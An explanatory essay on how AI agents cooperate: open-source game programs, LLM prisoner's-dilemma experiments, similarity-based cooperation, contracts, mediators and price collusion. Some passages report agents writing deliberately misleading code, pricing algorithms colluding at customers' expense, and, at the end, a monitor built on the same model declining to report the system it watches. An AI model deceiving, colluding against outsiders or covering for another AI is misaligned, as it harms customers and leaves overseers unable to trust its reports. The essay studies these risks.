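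A more robust program would run the other program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, Alice's runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and neither ever finishes. This is the same regress as "she thinks that I think". A program by Oesterheld avoids it with a random choice. 1% of the time it cooperates without running the other program, and otherwise it runs the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only 1% of the time.

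Language models can now write and read such programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and still 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with random strings, so it could follow the logic without recognising a famous strategy by name. The test is narrow, because a program that cooperates for those ten rounds could still defect in the eleventh, or take advantage of a partner who made a mistake.

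Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. After each match, the agents saw their opponent's code and could rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The second group, the cooperative agents, lost some payoff to the other two, but not much.

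Open code did not guarantee cooperation. The researchers used the payoffs to calculate which types of agent would spread in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximized their payoff took over. The deceptive agents also sometimes wrote code designed to mislead its reader. An agent reading a partner's code may therefore have to consider what the partner intended by writing it that way.

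Reading Alice's program also helps Bob only if he can be sure that she won't replace it before it runs. Nobody can yet work out a language model's strategy from the billions of numbers that produce its answers. To make its strategy readable, a model has to hand the decision to a short program, which can respond only to what the model accounted for when writing it.

If a partner's code isn't available, a machine can try to guess it. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model watches someone act and writes many short programs that might explain the behaviour. The method then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable programs and runs them to predict the next action. For example, if a household robot picks up a toy and puts it on a chair, programs that bring toys to chairs become more probable. The Bayesian Reciprocator works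 out what Alice values in a similar way, but with utility functions in place of programs.

Jha and colleagues argue that much of everyday life follows scripts, such as "wait for the green light, then go", and that an observer can use these to predict what people will do without inferring what they believe. Their method was up to 50% more accurate than competing methods, including one that inferred beliefs and goals. In a simple grid world, it predicted people's moves about as well as other people did. Kleiman-Weiner, who had argued a few months earlier that AI should ideally have a human-like theory of mind, was one of the two senior researchers on the project. The two positions are compatible, since a script is enough to predict someone's behavior until they depart from it. But the results weaken the case for inferring beliefs in routine situations.

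### Cooperating with a copy

The two-line program cooperates with exact copies of itself. A looser version of the idea is to cooperate with anyone who makes decisions in a similar way. Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability *s* that Bob will choose whatever she chooses, and that otherwise his choice has nothing to do with hers. If she gives, she loses *c*, but she can expect an extra *s* × *b* from Bob. By this reasoning, she should give if

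*s* > *c*/*b*

The Bayesian Reciprocator applies exactly the same threshold to its belief that its partner is a reciprocator.

Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning since 1969. Alice's choice doesn't cause Bob's, and whatever he does, she gains 1 by keeping, so under causal decision theory she should keep. Under evidential decision theory she should give, because her choice is evidence of what he will do. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that hardly anyone ever faces a near-copy of themselves, but software often could.

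*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine language models. The researchers told each model to maximize its points in a single prisoner's dilemma and showed both players a score for how similar their decision-making was. With these payoffs, the threshold was 50%.

| Model | How often it cooperated as the score rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Never at 0%, and always once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80% |
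| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then never at higher scores |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never |
| GPT-4o | Chose more or less at random, with a slow rise |

When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, so the score had a large effect on most of them.

Claude's reasoning at 100% makes sense from a causal point of view, though its results look strange. In one run, it argued that both players would notice that defecting was better whatever the other did, so both would defect. Other models also started from the fact that the two players would think alike, but concluded that they should cooperate.

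These models and the Bayesian Reciprocator both favour their own kind, but for different reasons. The Bayesian Reciprocator gives because it values its partner's payoff. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players. The difference would matter if the players took turns. Suppose Alice has already given and will never meet Bob again. Bob has seen her choice, so his own choice can't give him any more evidence about it. If he cares only about his own payoff, he should keep, however similar they are. A Bayesian Reciprocator in Bob's position would give if it thought well of Alice.

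The Bayesian Reciprocator also bases its belief on what its partner has done, while these models accepted a score they were given. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the researchers told them that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A swindler could therefore win the trust of a model that accepts such scores by making one up, without first giving it three rounds of gifts.

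An agent that relies on similarity therefore has to judge whether its partner reasons as it does about their choice. The researchers tried to measure this by comparing models' answers to existing tests, then gave the models the resulting similarity scores and let them play. When the scores came from answers to moral questions, the models achieved 73% of the possible gain from cooperating. When the scores came from very difficult academic questions, on which the models often disagreed, they achieved 2%. But when the models read each other's answers and reasoning on those academic questions and judged the similarity themselves, they found each other much more alike than their answers suggested, and achieved 62%.

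### Contracts and mediators

Alice and Bob could also change the game so that it matters less what either of them is like. Suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who keeps while the other gives must pay the giver 2.

| | Bob gives | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice gives** | Alice 2, Bob 2 | Alice 1, Bob 1 |
| **Alice keeps** | Alice 1, Bob 1 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

Now Alice does better by giving, no matter what Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. So she doesn't need to know whether he is kind, selfish or waiting for a chance to cheat her.

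A mediator can achieve much the same result without payments. Suppose Alice and Bob can each let a mediator choose for them. The mediator announces that it will give for both players if both sign up, and keep for anyone who signs up alone. If Bob signs up, Alice gets 2 by signing up too and at most 0 by choosing for herself. If he doesn't, she loses nothing by signing up, because the mediator keeps for her. This has the same effect as the two-line program, but the players no longer need identical code.

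*CoopEval* compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation. Six language models, instructed to maximize their own points, played four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game and a small version of the game about the quality of a service. With repetition, the same players kept meeting each other. With reputation, they met new partners each round and saw those partners' recent history. For contracts and mediators, the models wrote proposals, voted on them and played under the winning proposal. The table shows average scores, where 0 means everyone defected and 1 means everyone cooperated. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

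| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| New partners, with their record and their past partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that they differ in how easily a model can work out what to do. A contract states what each action will earn, and with a mediator, a model only has to decide whether to sign up. With reputation, a model has to interpret its partner's record, predict what the partner will do and decide how to respond.

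The models' reasoning fits this explanation. Under reputation, they mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of decisions, far more often than under any other mechanism. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. The better reputation norms require players to tell justified refusals from selfish ones. Seeing the records of past partners should have helped the models do this, but they scored lower with this information than without it.

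This result can support either side of the argument about theory of mind. Cooperation was most common where agents had least to infer, so a designer who can offer contracts may not need to improve the agents' theory of mind. But theory of mind ought to help most with reputation, which these models used badly. Better theory of mind might raise those scores, as might a shared norm for judging records, which the experiment didn't provide. Tewolde also cautions that the experiment tested only one or two versions of each mechanism.

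The average score for repetition understates how well it worked, because the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, lowered the average. After selection, the remaining players cooperated almost all the time. Agents that expect to meet the same capable partner again may not need a more elaborate mechanism to cooperate.

Contracts require someone who can check which players cooperated and enforce the payments. The players also need something they can transfer that both of them value. Whoever writes the contract has to know what the players want, or the payments may be too small to change their minds. The models were fairly good at proposing large enough payments. In the public goods game, 94% of their proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. In the trust game, where the two players have different roles, only half to two thirds of most models'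 proposals did so.

A contract also covers only the situations its drafters thought of, and some encounters are too brief to negotiate one. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, simulated two agents that start at opposite corners of a three-by-three grid and want to swap places. Without theory of mind, both took the shortest route, collided in the middle and got stuck. When one of them could model what the other believed and wanted, it expected the other to go through the middle, so it went around.

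This example doesn't show that the agents needed theory of mind. The agents without it assumed that the other was equally likely to make any possible move, so they weren't predicting each other's behaviour either. Simply predicting that the other agent would head straight for its corner might have prevented the collision, and so might a rule that everyone keeps to the right.

### Cooperation against outsiders

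When two shops compete on price, their customers benefit because the shops fail to cooperate. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them $1, and 100 customers each buy one. The customers go to whichever shop is cheaper. If both shops charge $3, they split the customers and make $100 each. If one cuts its price to $2.50, it gets all the customers and makes $150, while the other makes nothing. If both charge $2.50, they make $75 each. For the shops, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperating means keeping the price at $3. Each shop then makes $25 more than if both had cut their prices, and customers pay the extra $50.

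An agent that cares only about its own profit today would cut the price, but a Bayesian Reciprocator might not. Suppose it is certain that the other shop is also a reciprocator, and it gives its customers the weight of 0.5 that it gives to strangers. If it keeps the price at $3, it values the result at 100 + 100 = 200. If it cuts the price, it values its own profit at 150 and its customers' saving of $50 at 25, for a total of 175. It therefore keeps the price high out of concern for its competitor. Customers have little chance to earn a higher weight, since they can't do much for a shop except buy from it.

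Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that this kind of cooperation could become a problem as more firms let AI set their prices, citing seven works from 2017 to 2022. Bertrand and colleagues prove in a 2025 paper, cited in *CoopEval*, that simple learning programs can learn to collude in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by playing against themselves. Such programs don't need theory of mind or any instruction to collude.

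The other routes to cooperation would work for the shops too. Networks like those that Weis and colleagues trained might learn to keep prices high, since the shops also face a prisoner's dilemma. If two shops bought the same pricing software, their copies would pass the two-line program's test and have a similarity score of 100%. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) points out that agents that can bargain can also make deals at everyone else's expense, as a cartel does.

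A court can refuse to enforce a price-fixing contract, but pricing programs that learn to collude may do so without one. A regulator who sees two shops raise their prices together has to work out whether their costs have gone up or they have stopped competing. Open code would make this easier, because the regulator could run a shop's pricing program and see how it responds when a competitor cuts its price.

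The same danger arises when one AI system checks another. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that some approaches to AI safety rely on competition between AI systems. If a monitor runs on the same model as the system it watches, and cooperates with anything that reasons as it does, it may not report what it should. Using a model from another company might help, but *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that models from different companies also judged each other to be very similar.
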